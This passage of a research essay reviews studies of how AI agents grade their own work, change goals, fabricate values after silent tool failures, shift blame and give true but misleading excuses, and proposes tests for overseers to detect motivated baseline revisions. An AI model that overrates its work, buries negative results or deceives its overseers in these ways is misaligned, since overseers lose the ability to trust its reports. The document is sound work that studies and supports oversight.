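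An agent can also ask, in a single request, for a larger revision in its favour than the evidence supports. Mullally and Rossi's most convincing comparison was between the index a fund added and the index that fitted it best. Similarly, the build agent proposed 62%, 12 points below the 74% that the crossed comparison supported. An honest mistake could explain that gap, but a long run of such mistakes, all in the agent's favour, would be harder to explain innocently.

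Applying a revised benchmark to past results lets a fund turn a record of losses into one of gains, but it is sometimes right, as with the broken tasks in Terminal-Bench. In those cases, the correction should cover every result that the error affected. If the build agent says that the checker wrongly failed some of its last 50 repairs, the overseer should also use the corrected checker on the first 150, which could raise the old baseline along with the recent score.

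Mullally and Rossi's proposed rule may also be too strict for an agent. It is fair to hold a fund to its index because the fund chose it, but the build agent didn't choose when the registry changed. If the registry's own records show that jobs became harder after job 150, the overseer can reasonably judge jobs 151 to 200 by a new baseline, even though the agent asked for it only after job 200. The date of the change should also come from those records. Keeping the old and new baselines side by side would make any such adjustment visible.

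**Benefit to the reviser** helps the overseer decide which revisions to check more than it helps establish what happened. Funds gained new money after changing their benchmarks, so they had a reason to change them, but a justified reduction also benefits whoever has to meet the baseline. A request that doesn't benefit the reviser, or that harms it, is more informative. If an agent reports that the registry has become easier to use and asks for a higher baseline, the overseer has little reason to suspect an excuse.

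None of the signs directly shows what the agent would have claimed if its results had been better. Finding this out requires experiments that change the outcome while keeping the other evidence the same.

### Which signs could apply to an AI agent

An overseer can measure the timing, direction and retroactive application of an agent's revisions from logs and earlier reports, whether or not the agent has anything like a self-image. An agent that handles thousands of jobs may leave a better record than a fund that changes its benchmark twice in 13 years. But its revisions may not be independent. Fifty copies of one model could make the same honest mistake about the same registry, and that should not count as fifty pieces of evidence.

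It is harder to tell whether an agent benefits from revising its baseline than whether a fund does. A fund earns fees on the money it attracts, but an agent may gain nothing from a lower baseline. The overseer would need to know whether favourable verdicts affect the agent's training, instructions or continued use. Even an agent that no longer benefits from excuses might still produce them, because earlier training rewarded reports that made its work look successful.

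In the human evidence, the differences between people and the effects of feeling threatened depend most on self-image. The students in the radio experiment gained nothing from defending an imaginary station, yet those who thought highly of themselves showed the stronger effect. The questionnaire that measured their self-image has no established equivalent for a language model. Audia and Brion also suggest that people assess themselves more realistically when they expect scrutiny before they act, and become more defensive when it comes after a failure. An overseer shouldn't assume that an agent will respond the same way.

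The mutual funds are a closer comparison because their behaviour can be explained without self-image. Investors rewarded funds for beating an index that the funds could choose. If an overseer rewards an agent for meeting a baseline that the agent can revise, training could produce the same pattern.

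## How AI agents account for their own failures

No experiment seems to have directly tested whether AI agents learn to move their own baselines as mutual funds do. But several 2026 studies recorded how agents grade their own work, what they report when they miss a goal, and whom they blame when something goes wrong.

### Lenient self-grading

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. After each edit, a program simulated a fixed group of visitors and counted the signups. The count depended only on features of the site, such as page size and the number of signup steps. The program ran on a separate network, and the researchers checked before every run that the agent couldn't reach it.

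The agent made 54 edits over nine runs and predicted each time that the edit would increase signups. In 56% of cases, signups fell or stayed the same. This doesn't show that the agent lied about a failure it knew of, because it made the predictions before anyone had counted the signups, and an agent asked for improvements will naturally call its edits improvements. But since it made the same prediction for every edit, the predictions were useless for telling good edits from bad ones.

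The researchers also varied who decided whether to keep an edit. In three runs the agent's own word was enough. In another three, a stronger model read the site's files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to reject edits by default, and they warned that decorative additions could put visitors off. In the last three runs, the simulated signup count decided. Each set of three runs happened to contain eight edits that helped and ten that didn't:

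| Who decided | Unhelpful edits accepted | Helpful edits rejected | Average signups at the best point | Average signups at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The signup count | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The last row contains only zeros because a rule that accepts only edits with more signups can't make either mistake. The first two rows are more informative. In one run where the agent decided whether to accept each edit, its first three edits raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise, an email box and a testimonial, and signups fell to 91, but the agent described all six edits as improvements.

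The stronger model made mistakes in both directions, so it wasn't simply lenient. It accepted a new banner that lost 23 signups and rejected two edits that would have gained 15 and 16. It could see the page but didn't know how visitors would respond to it. The same model made no mistakes on a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files. When acceptance depended on the agent's own word, half of the edits on that task still achieved nothing.

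This was a small pilot with one agent model. The researchers wrote the formula for visitor behavior, and a different formula would change the exact error rates. The signup count can also be misleading. The third helpful edit the stronger model rejected removed a verification step, which raised signups by seven but would have let in unverified accounts. An overseer who counts only passing builds could similarly reward the build agent for deleting a failing test.

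The stronger model lacked information, but a model can also misjudge its own work when it has all the information it needs, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). They had ten models rate actions such as code patches on a scale of 0 to 10. In some trials, a patch appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In others, the model rated the patch after writing it, either in the same reply or in its next one.

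On one set of coding problems, a model rating patches in a new conversation gave a patch that passed its tests a higher rating than one that failed 99% of the time (a statistic called AUROC). This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the reply after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. Ratings rose most for patches that failed, which are the ones an overseer most needs to hear about. In a test with insecure code, one model's bias made it five times as likely to approve a patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 in a new conversation but 0 after leaking them itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

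Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point. In the coding tests, placing another model's patch in the conversation as if the rater had written it also had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had itself produced the work earlier in the conversation, and giving it more time to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

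The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the conversations were much shorter than a typical agent's run. But the remedy is easy to apply. The build agent's overseer can paste a repair into a new conversation and ask there whether the repair is any good.

### When a self-assessment is free to disagree

A claim is evidence only if the agent would be less likely to make it when it is false. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

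odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim if true) / P(claim if false)

The website agent called every edit an improvement, so it approved 100% of both the helpful and the unhelpful edits, a ratio of 1. Eight of every 18 edits helped, so the chance that an edit had helped was 44%, and the agent's approval did not change it. The stronger model accepted 62.5% of the helpful edits and 40% of the unhelpful ones, a ratio of about 1.6, so its approval raised the chance from 44% to 56%. A self-assessment is informative only if it can contradict the agent's conclusion and is based on evidence that makes it do so more often when the conclusion is wrong.

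An assessor who reads the agent's conclusion first can lose some of that freedom. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each handled one step, from certifying raw materials to stocking a shop. Arslan inserted a fault into the paperwork at one of the first five steps. Each agent filed a report, in which it could name the step where it suspected the fault began. A separate auditor model then read the reports and named a step itself.

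When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and none of them had suspected the right step, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Deleting only the clause that named the suspected step raised the auditor's accuracy to 45.2%. Giving the auditor the original documents instead of the reports raised its accuracy to 60.3%.

The clause was useful when one of the agents was right. In those cases, deleting it lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. The overall benefit of deleting it therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong:

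change in accuracy = P(wrong) × 41.2 − P(right) × 14.7

Deleting the clause improves the auditor's overall accuracy when the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time. For agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the break-even point is about 25%. Those agents were wrong in 27% of cases, and deleting the clause barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy.

Arslan repeated the test with a chain of agents that built, tested and released software. Deleting the clause raised the auditor's accuracy from 6.8% to 54.5% when the GPT-4.1 Mini agents were wrong, and did not clearly lower it when they were right. Using GPT-5 as the auditor for the original supply chain didn't solve the problem. It found the true step 5.0% of the time when it could see the same agents' wrong suggestions, and 28.1% of the time when it couldn't.

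The auditor also almost never raised a concern on its own. In 7,996 cases with no fault and no complaint from any agent, it made no allegations. When an agent did raise a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time with one agent model and 62.6% with the other. An overseer who asks a second model to check the build agent's explanation should therefore show it the logs first and leave out the claim about the registry.

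### Changed goals and invented reasons

An agent that misses its goal can also change what it measures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on the same 100 research tasks. Each agent planned a study, ran it, wrote it up and reviewed its own report. An AI judge compared all 800 reports with the code, data and logs behind them.

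According to the judge, in 68.1% of runs the agent replaced the required measure with one it could meet more easily. In 78.1% it overstated its results or buried negative ones. In the most common failure, seen in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical flaw during its self-review but still reported its original conclusion.

One of these agents was testing whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. Its abstract opened by reporting that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, explaining only 7.6% of the variation in the data, when the agent itself noted that such networks typically explain more than 60%. In its own review, the agent concluded that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have helped,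 but the agent did neither.

Another agent had to do well on average across six problems. It correctly saw that one very bad result was lowering its average, tried once to improve it, and failed. It then used its remaining effort on a problem where it had already beaten the reference score, much as managers sometimes give priority to a goal they are already meeting. It also wrote in its log that it had beaten the reference on five of the six problems, when it had done so on four.

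These percentages are uncertain. Human experts who labelled 50 of the runs agreed with about 85% of the failures that the judge reported there, but Fei and colleagues give no agreement figures for individual types of failure, and they have less confidence in the group that includes flaws noted and then ignored. It is also unclear why an agent would note a flaw and then ignore it. The instructions required a self-review but didn't require the agent to act on it. The agent may not have been trying to hide the flaw, since hiding it would have been easier without writing it down. It might have criticised the work because it was writing a review, then promoted the work because it was writing an abstract.

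*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changed its goal more openly. The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each. The people who wrote those papers then graded the results and rejected both.

For one question, the agent had to find a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left before its deadline, it gave up on building a detector and set out to show that none could exist. A researcher who co-wrote the original paper called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". The build agent makes a similar leap when it treats its 62% as the most any agent could achieve.

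This change of goal wasn't necessarily an excuse, because the agent had to produce a paper and had no option to report that it had found no answer. Kirgis and colleagues also looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments and found no significant cases in the final work. The agents started with more impressive claims and dropped them when the evidence turned out to be weak.

That is hard to reconcile with the finding that agents buried negative results in most of the 800 research runs, especially since Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both studies. The two agents in the smaller study had several days, repeated AI reviews, and instructions to double-check the results of the helper agents they supervised. People read those agents' logs, whereas an AI judge labelled the 800 runs. Any of these differences could help explain the contrast, but two projects are too few to tell which.

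The agents' self-reviews in the smaller study never recommended accepting either paper, and the agents usually responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The rejections matched the human experts' judgments, but both papers were poor, so we can't tell whether the self-reviews would have recommended accepting a good one.

The clearest evidence on invented answers and reasons comes from a simpler situation, in which a tool fails to return what the agent needs. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up facts such as an account balance, using tools that they had set up to fail every time. Some tools returned an error. Others reported success but returned something useless. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool hadn't properly supplied, or refused for a false reason such as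 a lack of permission. Each row of the table covers 86 questions:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
| --- | --- |
| "Success", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |
| "Success", with garbled text | 23.3% |
| "Success", with outdated information | 18.6% |
| "Success", without the relevant field | 14.0% |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1% |
| "Success", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
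| A server error | 0.0% |
| A timeout error | 0.0% |

The model was honest whenever the tool's failure was explicit. Silent failures are harder for agents in general, and many of the checks that agents wrote for their own game programs missed them. The build agent will probably report a clear error from the registry, but its account is less reliable if the registry supplies an old package list without warning.

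Almost all of the dishonest responses were invented or useless values. The model gave a false reason for refusing in no more than 1.74% of responses under any prompt. An overseer who doesn't know what the tool can do could easily overestimate that figure by mistaking true explanations for excuses. The researchers left 336 of their original 1,024 questions out of the main analysis because they asked for something the tool was never meant to provide. A model that refused to answer those questions for that reason was telling the truth. An AI judge labelled some of these refusals false, but a person checked ten of them and found that none were.

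One extra instruction cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. It told the model to begin by stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, and listed what counted as a failure. Instructions that only told the model to check the tool's output worked less well. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an approved way of not answering. Their evidence comes mainly from one model, and one person checked a sample of only 30 labels.

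### Who gets the blame

In psychology, "actor-observer asymmetry" is the tendency to blame our own failures on circumstances and other people's on their character or ability. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models for the same tendency in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They had GPT-5.1 invent 200 records of failed work in which either the agent or something outside it could plausibly be at fault. Six models read each record twice, once as the agent and once as an outside auditor, and each time had to choose whether the cause was internal or external to the agent.

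In 5% to 31% of cases, depending on the model and the type of record, a model blamed outside causes when assigned the role of the agent but blamed the agent when assigned the role of the auditor. The opposite happened in 1% to 10% of cases. Random variation would cause switches in both directions, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The assigned role is the likely cause, since the record was the same both times.

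The models still accepted blame more often than not when the work was for a human user. In the agent's role, they blamed the agent in 55 to 95 of these 100 records. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both points of view in 94 of them.

None of the invented failures had a correct explanation, so the asymmetry could mean that the auditor was too harsh rather than that the agent was too easy on itself. The models also hadn't done the work, and may have been imitating how people in each role usually talk. Li and colleagues ran further tests on failures with a known cause, but they told the models to be a defensive executor or a critical observer, so some defensiveness was to be expected.

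They also trained a small model to state its first reaction, argue against it, and then decide from the evidence. On questions about financial reports, this model's asymmetry was 5.4%, compared with 13.5% to 24.8% for three larger models without the training. On database questions, its asymmetry was 10.2%, barely below the 10.4% of the best larger model.

Arslan's supply chain at first seemed to provide stronger evidence of self-excuse. The chain's six steps were divided among several companies, and agents were much worse at locating a fault when it had begun at their own company:

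| Agents' model | Companies in the chain | Correct when the fault began at the agent's company | Correct when it began elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3 | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6 | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 18.5% | 63.8% |

The agents' apparent protection of their employers is confounded with their position in the chain, because an agent whose own company is at fault is also, on average, closer to where the fault began. With six companies, each company has only one step, so that agent is always at the step where the fault entered. It sees the fault in the material it has just received and reasonably concludes that someone earlier caused it. An agent further down the chain doesn't face the same confusion.

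To check whether the agents were excusing themselves, Arslan gave all six steps to one company, which left them no rival to blame. How often agents one step after the fault located it still depended on position in the chain. The rates at three positions were 97.7%, 16.4% and 5.4% with one company, and 97.6%, 17.3% and 1.6% with three. The apparent self-excuse disappeared once position was held fixed. Position may have mattered so much partly because GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step for missing records 95% of the time, wherever the fault was.

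The build agent could show the same pattern. Builds often fail while downloading packages, so the registry's name appears in the logs whether the registry changed, an access key expired or the agent wrote the wrong version number. Even an honest agent that relies on those logs would blame the registry too often. To find out whether the build agent favours itself, the overseer would have to compare its explanation with one from another agent that had seen the same logs at the same point.

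The supply-chain result doesn't rule out self-excuse in general, because the experimenters had inserted the faults and the agents hadn't caused them. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave agents partial control over the outcome. They created 800 agents from Llama-3.3-70B and assigned each a cautious, neutral or bold attitude to risk. The agents played a foraging game in pairs, where moving further out brought more food but a greater risk of attack. The midpoint of the two players' choices determined the result for both. After each round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

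The agents took more credit for successes than blame for failures, but the gap was smaller than it was for people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap averaged 0.031 for the agents and was 0.081 for 764 people who played the same game.

For each step that a bolder agent went further out than its partner, it claimed 0.049 more of the credit after a success but accepted only 0.036 more of the blame after an attack. Bolder people claimed 0.042 more of the credit and accepted 0.066 more of the blame. By the same pattern, cautious agents shifted less of the blame to their bolder partners than cautious people did. How agents assigned responsibility also did little to predict how far they would move towards their partners' choices, once the researchers accounted for how far apart the choices were, so an agent that accepts blame may not change what it does.

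These studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Giving a model a role can change whom it blames for a failure it had no part in. Belonging to a company at fault had no clear effect once position was accounted for. Sharing in a real outcome produced a small bias, although only one model has been tested for this.

### Incompetence, agreeable habit or self-serving bias

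An agent that gives a false account of its failure may be unable to tell what went wrong. It may also tend to give whatever answer the request or the conversation so far seems to invite, or to slant its account to make itself look good. These causes call for different remedies. More information or a better model could help an agent that cannot tell what went wrong, and asking a neutral question in a new conversation could reduce the tendency to give the invited answer. If the agent slants its account in its own favor, the overseer has a reason to rely less on that account.

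All three could explain why the website agent called every edit an improvement. The cause is clearer for the stronger model that judged the edits. It overrated some edits and underrated others, and these errors disappeared when it could see what counted as success, so it mainly lacked information.

Incompetence can't fully explain why models overrate patches they have just written, because the same models judged the same patches accurately in a new conversation. A habit of agreeing with what they have already said seems more likely than a wish to protect a reputation, since telling a model that the patch was its own changed its rating so little. But Khullar and colleagues found a weaker effect when another model's patch was in the same place in the conversation, so something about the model's own work does matter. Researchers could test the two explanations by having a model criticise its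 own patch before rating it. A model that merely sticks to what it has already said should give a low rating, while a self-serving one should drift back towards a high rating.

The supply-chain auditor had no work of its own to defend, yet it adopted the agents' wrong conclusions most of the time, so deference alone can cause large errors. The tool failures also provide little evidence about self-serving bias, because a broken tool doesn't reflect badly on the agent, which has nothing to lose by admitting to it. The results are consistent with a model that sometimes misses a silent failure and is inclined to give an answer when asked for one. Research agents that wrote down a fatal flaw had clearly noticed it, but that doesn't explain why they kept the conclusion.

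The foraging game is the most direct evidence of self-serving bias, because the agents made real choices and then judged the results. The bias was small, and the model may have picked it up from human writing. Where the bias came from makes little practical difference to an overseer, because an excuse learned by imitation can change a baseline as easily as any other.

The build agent's overseer can narrow down the possibilities by giving a new copy of the agent the same logs and registry notices, without the original explanation or the request for a lower baseline. If the copy also blames the registry, either the evidence supports that diagnosis or the model misreads it, and only outside evidence can settle which. If repeated tests produce different diagnoses, the evidence doesn't support a confident answer. If the copy consistently blames something else, the original conversation probably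 influenced the agent's explanation, through habit or self-interest.

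## Testing whether the explanation depends on the outcome

To test whether a revision is motivated, an overseer can run many copies of the agent and change only one thing between them: what the agent stands to gain, the score it sees, or the evidence about the environment. The overseer can also track how the agent's confidence in its explanation changes as it reasons. Both methods use only what the agent writes and does, whereas activation probes require access to the model's internals.

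### Removing the motive

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated company in which AI agents arrange their employees' work over Slack. One employee, Alice, has told a colleague in private that she refuses to work with Bob, who has repeatedly harassed her. Her agent can read those messages, but its instructions strictly forbid it to reveal them.

In one experiment, a colleague called George asks whether Alice could help him with something at 4pm, for an hour at most. Bob's agent then proposes 4pm, Bob's only free hour, for the first meeting of a project that needs someone with Alice's skills. Alice's agent can accept George's request and then tell everyone that she is busy. The researchers counted the runs in which the agent explicitly gave the 4pm appointment as a reason to refuse the project and presented it as fixed:

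| Model | Runs with the excuse, out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 1 |

These counts alone don't show that the appointment was an excuse, because a conscientious agent might treat any accepted appointment as binding. So the researchers ran a control in which Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, while George's request and Bob's calendar stayed the same. Alice joined Bob's project in all 62 usable runs. In 58 of them, her agent asked George to reschedule or declined his 4pm slot, sometimes telling him that the meeting with Bob couldn't move.

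The experiment is convincing because it has a control. George's appointment was real, so an overseer who checked Alice's calendar would have confirmed the agent's story. Only the comparison with the control shows that the agent treated the appointment as immovable when it had a reason to. The build agent could likewise cite a real registry change but present it as a harder limit than it is.

A model's honesty in one situation poorly predicted its honesty in another. In the main version of the experiment, which offered no ready-made excuse, GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases. Kimi K3 made a false or misleading statement in every case, but seldom used George's appointment as an excuse in the version that offered it. The two versions also differed in how strictly they forbade disclosure, which may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's change. Claude Opus 5 withdrew the excuse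 in all four runs where it had used it, sometimes within the same message, but kept refusing the project.

For the open models, Taraz and colleagues could also read the reasoning behind the messages. In all 14 runs they examined where an agent used the excuse, the agent identified Bob as the real reason, decided not to say so, and gave the appointment as the reason instead. In eight, it noted that it had created the conflict itself. Eleven considered moving George, but none offered to do so for Bob's project, although 13 treated the appointment as movable when that would help Alice get the other project. Thirteen reasoned that inventing a reason would be dishonest but that choosing a true, misleading one was acceptable.

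Agents in the main version often argued away their own doubts. Of 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 41 made a false claim, such as that she was well prepared for a project she had privately said she would fail at. Twenty of the 41 acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false or that they couldn't verify it. Eighteen of those 20 talked themselves out of the doubt before sending the claim, and 12 came to treat the claim as true. One agent reasoned that calling its employee strong for the project would contradict her own assessment, but later concluded that this was "not a lie".

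Telling agents never to lie on their employee's behalf didn't help. Of 100 agents given that instruction, 28 made false claims, compared with 30 of 100 without it. The number that made a false claim without first acknowledging the problem rose from 9 to 16 with the instruction. The difference is small, but it suggests the instruction may have discouraged agents from acknowledging the problem more than it discouraged them from lying.

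These results all come from one invented workplace, with ten runs per model, and some of the agents suspected they were being tested. The agents were also protecting someone else's secret for a sympathetic reason, so an agent defending its own record might behave better or worse.

To adapt the experiment, the build agent's overseer could give two groups of copies the same logs, registry notices and score of 31 out of 50. One group learns that the overseer will use its report to decide whether to replace the agent. The other learns that the decision has already been made and that the report is for the registry's maintainers. The overseer then compares how often each group blames the registry and, more importantly, whether each describes the new interface as an obstacle or as something a one-line fix would solve. The second comparison corresponds to whether George's appointment could be moved.

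If the groups give the same account, this particular incentive probably isn't shaping it. But an agent that learned during training to make excuses may make them out of habit when nothing is at stake, or may not believe what the overseer says about the stakes. A difference between the groups can also mislead, because an agent that thinks its report matters less may write a shorter one and leave out the registry. Asking every copy to name the most likely cause reduces that problem. The groups also need to be large enough. With ten copies in each, five excuses in one group and none in the other would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but four and none would not.

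### Reversing the result

The most direct test is to keep the evidence about the environment fixed and change the score. The proposed design below applies the definition of a motivated revision to the build agent, and nobody appears to have run it.

The overseer lets the agent finish its 50 jobs and copies the conversation just before the score arrives. Starting from the agent's own conversation matters because models judge their work more kindly there than in a new one, as Khullar and colleagues found. Each copy then sees the same registry notice, the same ten logs from failed builds, and one of the scores below:

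| Registry notice | Score | What an even-handed agent would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A change that may break builds | 31 of 50 | Report the change and estimate how much harm it did |
| The same change | 40 of 50 | Report the change, with a lower estimate of the harm |
| A change that should make builds easier | 45 of 50 | Report the change and propose a higher baseline |

An agent fails the test if it mentions the harmful change only after the low score, or if it asks for a lower baseline in the first case but credits its own skill in the third. If the agent mentions the change in 90% of reports after a low score and 60% after a normal one, about 30 copies in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. That is fewer than the hundreds of builds needed to measure the registry's effect, and each copy only has to write a report.

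The estimates of harm need more care, because a low score is itself evidence that builds have become harder. Suppose that, from the notice and logs alone, there is a 50% chance that the registry change lowered the success rate by 6 points. Suppose there is also an independent 50% chance that the agent got worse and lost 12 points. Bayes' rule then gives a 63% chance that the registry change lowered the success rate if the score is 31, and a 35% chance if the score is 40. An honest agent's confidence would therefore differ by 28 percentage points between the two groups, and an overseer who expected no difference would accuse it unfairly.

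Better evidence about the environment can remove most of that gap. The overseer could tell every copy that the frozen reference succeeded on 74% of several hundred builds in the new environment. Fifty more jobs by a different agent then add almost no information about how hard builds have become, so the proposed baseline should be close to 74% whichever score the agent sees. If one copy proposes 62% after the low score while another keeps 80% after the normal one, the agent is fitting the baseline to the result.

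The overseer should compare a baseline increase after a windfall with a baseline cut in log-odds rather than percentage points. Under the exam formula, a cut of 18 points from 80% corresponds to a rise of only 11 points, but the two changes are equal in log-odds.

A model may also respond more strongly to bad news than to good news, even when its own performance isn't at issue. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested how models revise a patient's estimated risk. Strong evidence that the patient was getting worse moved their estimates by 19.65 percentage points more than matching evidence of improvement. The asymmetry remained after the researchers allowed for how far each estimate could still rise or fall. The models had no record of their own to protect. A build agent with the same tendency would lower its baseline more readily than it would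 raise it, which would look self-serving. The overseer can test for this by showing the same notices and scores to copies told that they are assessing another agent. If the asymmetry is just as large in those copies, self-interest doesn't explain it.

At least one group has to see a false score. An agent that can look up its own test results may notice that the score is false, and agents that come to expect false scores from overseers will have good reason to doubt true ones. The overseer can limit both problems by using disposable copies that can't access the records, and by never sending a false score to the agent that continues working.

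### Varying the evidence

An agent could pass both tests by blaming the registry every time, whatever the score or the stakes, so the overseer also needs to know whether the explanation changes with the evidence.

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, developed a test of this kind for agents that rewrite themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system in which coding agents edit their own code to improve. For most edits, it picks one of the agent's failed tasks at random, a reasoning model reads the log and proposes an improvement, and a coding agent implements it. If the failure shown has no influence on the edit, it is just one failure among many, and the edit should fix it about as often as it fixes the others. So for each edit:

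directedness = result on the failure shown − average result on the other failures

A result is 1 if the edited agent now succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The failures must be chosen at random, because if the system picked the easiest ones, even edits made without the logs would fix them more often.

In 12 of 145 edits, the new version fixed the failure shown, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. Its success rate was 8.3% on the failures shown and 11.6% on the others, a difference well within the range of chance. The test had about an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

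A plausible account of how a failure led to a change is therefore weak evidence that it did. The edits may still have been useful and the diagnoses right, since the system asks for general improvements and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. Rong He cites a similar result from *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that automatic methods of improving a model's instructions work about as well with deliberately wrong feedback.

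In controlled experiments, two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, revised their own written instructions after seeing a failed question and its correct answer. Qwen3-4B corrected its answer to a question 20 percentage points more often when it had seen that question than when it had seen another failed question from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

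Responding to the evidence didn't guarantee a good revision. In an earlier experiment with Qwen3-4B, 14 of 27 revisions fixed the question shown, about twice as many as expected by chance, but the revisions lowered the overall score by 19 points on average. Many of them rewrote a line that controlled the length and format of answers.

An agent can also misdiagnose its failures in ways that make it look worse. In one experiment, a planted rule required the model to write counts in words, so it lost marks for answering "five" instead of "5". In 6 of 12 cases, the model concluded that it had failed to follow the rule, when following it had caused the error. None of the 12 revisions solved the problem.

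For the build agent, the overseer can first replay the 19 failed repairs in the saved old environment to find which ones the registry change contributed to. Each copy of the agent then sees the registry notice and one randomly chosen log, and names a cause. Suppose the copies blame the registry for 90% of the failures it contributed to and 85% of the others. They are then only 1.06 times as likely to blame the registry when it contributed as when it didn't. If the overseer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the registry contributed to a failure, hearing a copy blame it should raise that to about 51%.

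That result would make the agent's diagnosis almost worthless, but it wouldn't establish a motive. The notice may have led the agent to suspect the registry, or the logs may not contain enough information to tell the causes apart. An agent can also fail the test for a good reason, because if the registry broke all 19 builds, every log should lead to the same explanation. In one of Rong He's experiments, an agent wrote short programs to answer questions about a shop's orders. Seeing another failure of the same type helped it as much as seeing the actual failure, because the two shared a cause. The overseer therefore needs failures with different known causes, and may have to create some, for example by letting an access key expire.

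Passing the test also does not rule out a motive, because an agent can respond to evidence and still select the parts that suit it. The agents that protected Alice, for example, read the calendars closely and used what they found there.

### Checking how beliefs move

The overseer can also examine how the agent's confidence changes while it considers a failure. An honest reasoner often changes its mind, but it shouldn't be able to predict in which direction.

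Suppose the build agent is 60% confident that the registry made builds harder, and is about to learn whether other teams' builds are failing too. It thinks there is an 80% chance of such failures if the registry is to blame and a 30% chance if it isn't. Overall, it should expect to hear of failures 60% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3). Bayes' rule raises its confidence to 80% if it does and lowers it to 30% if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is the confidence it started with:

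0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

This is the martingale property. If the agent expected the news to leave it 70% confident on average, it should already be 70% confident.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They record a model's belief before and after a stretch of reasoning, on many questions, and fit a straight line:

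change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. It is zero for an ideal reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the researchers call entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, for instance, the average change in a belief that starts at 80% is 6 percentage points higher than in one that starts at 20%.

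The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Asking the models to think critically barely reduced the score. On the forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions.

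Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the beliefs by reading the text. Its estimates correlated well with those of two human readers, though each reader checked only about 20 questions.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found the opposite pattern. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best combination of ingredients in problems such as designing proteins and improving chemical reactions. Over ten rounds, they proposed a few experiments at a time and saw the results. The models changed their beliefs too much in response to new results, so their scores were negative in every round. The first results changed their beliefs about three times as much as later ones did.

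Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original score. Suppose a judge misreads a steady belief of 60% as 70%, then reads it correctly the next time. The belief seems to have fallen by 10 points. Unusually high readings will tend to be followed by falls and unusually low ones by rises, so measurement error alone makes a rational agent seem to over-react. In a simulation, a perfectly rational agent scored −0.035. The researchers corrected this by using the previous reading to predict the latest change, because its error is unrelated to the errors in the two readings that define the change:

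corrected M = Cov(latest change, previous belief) / Cov(current belief, previous belief)

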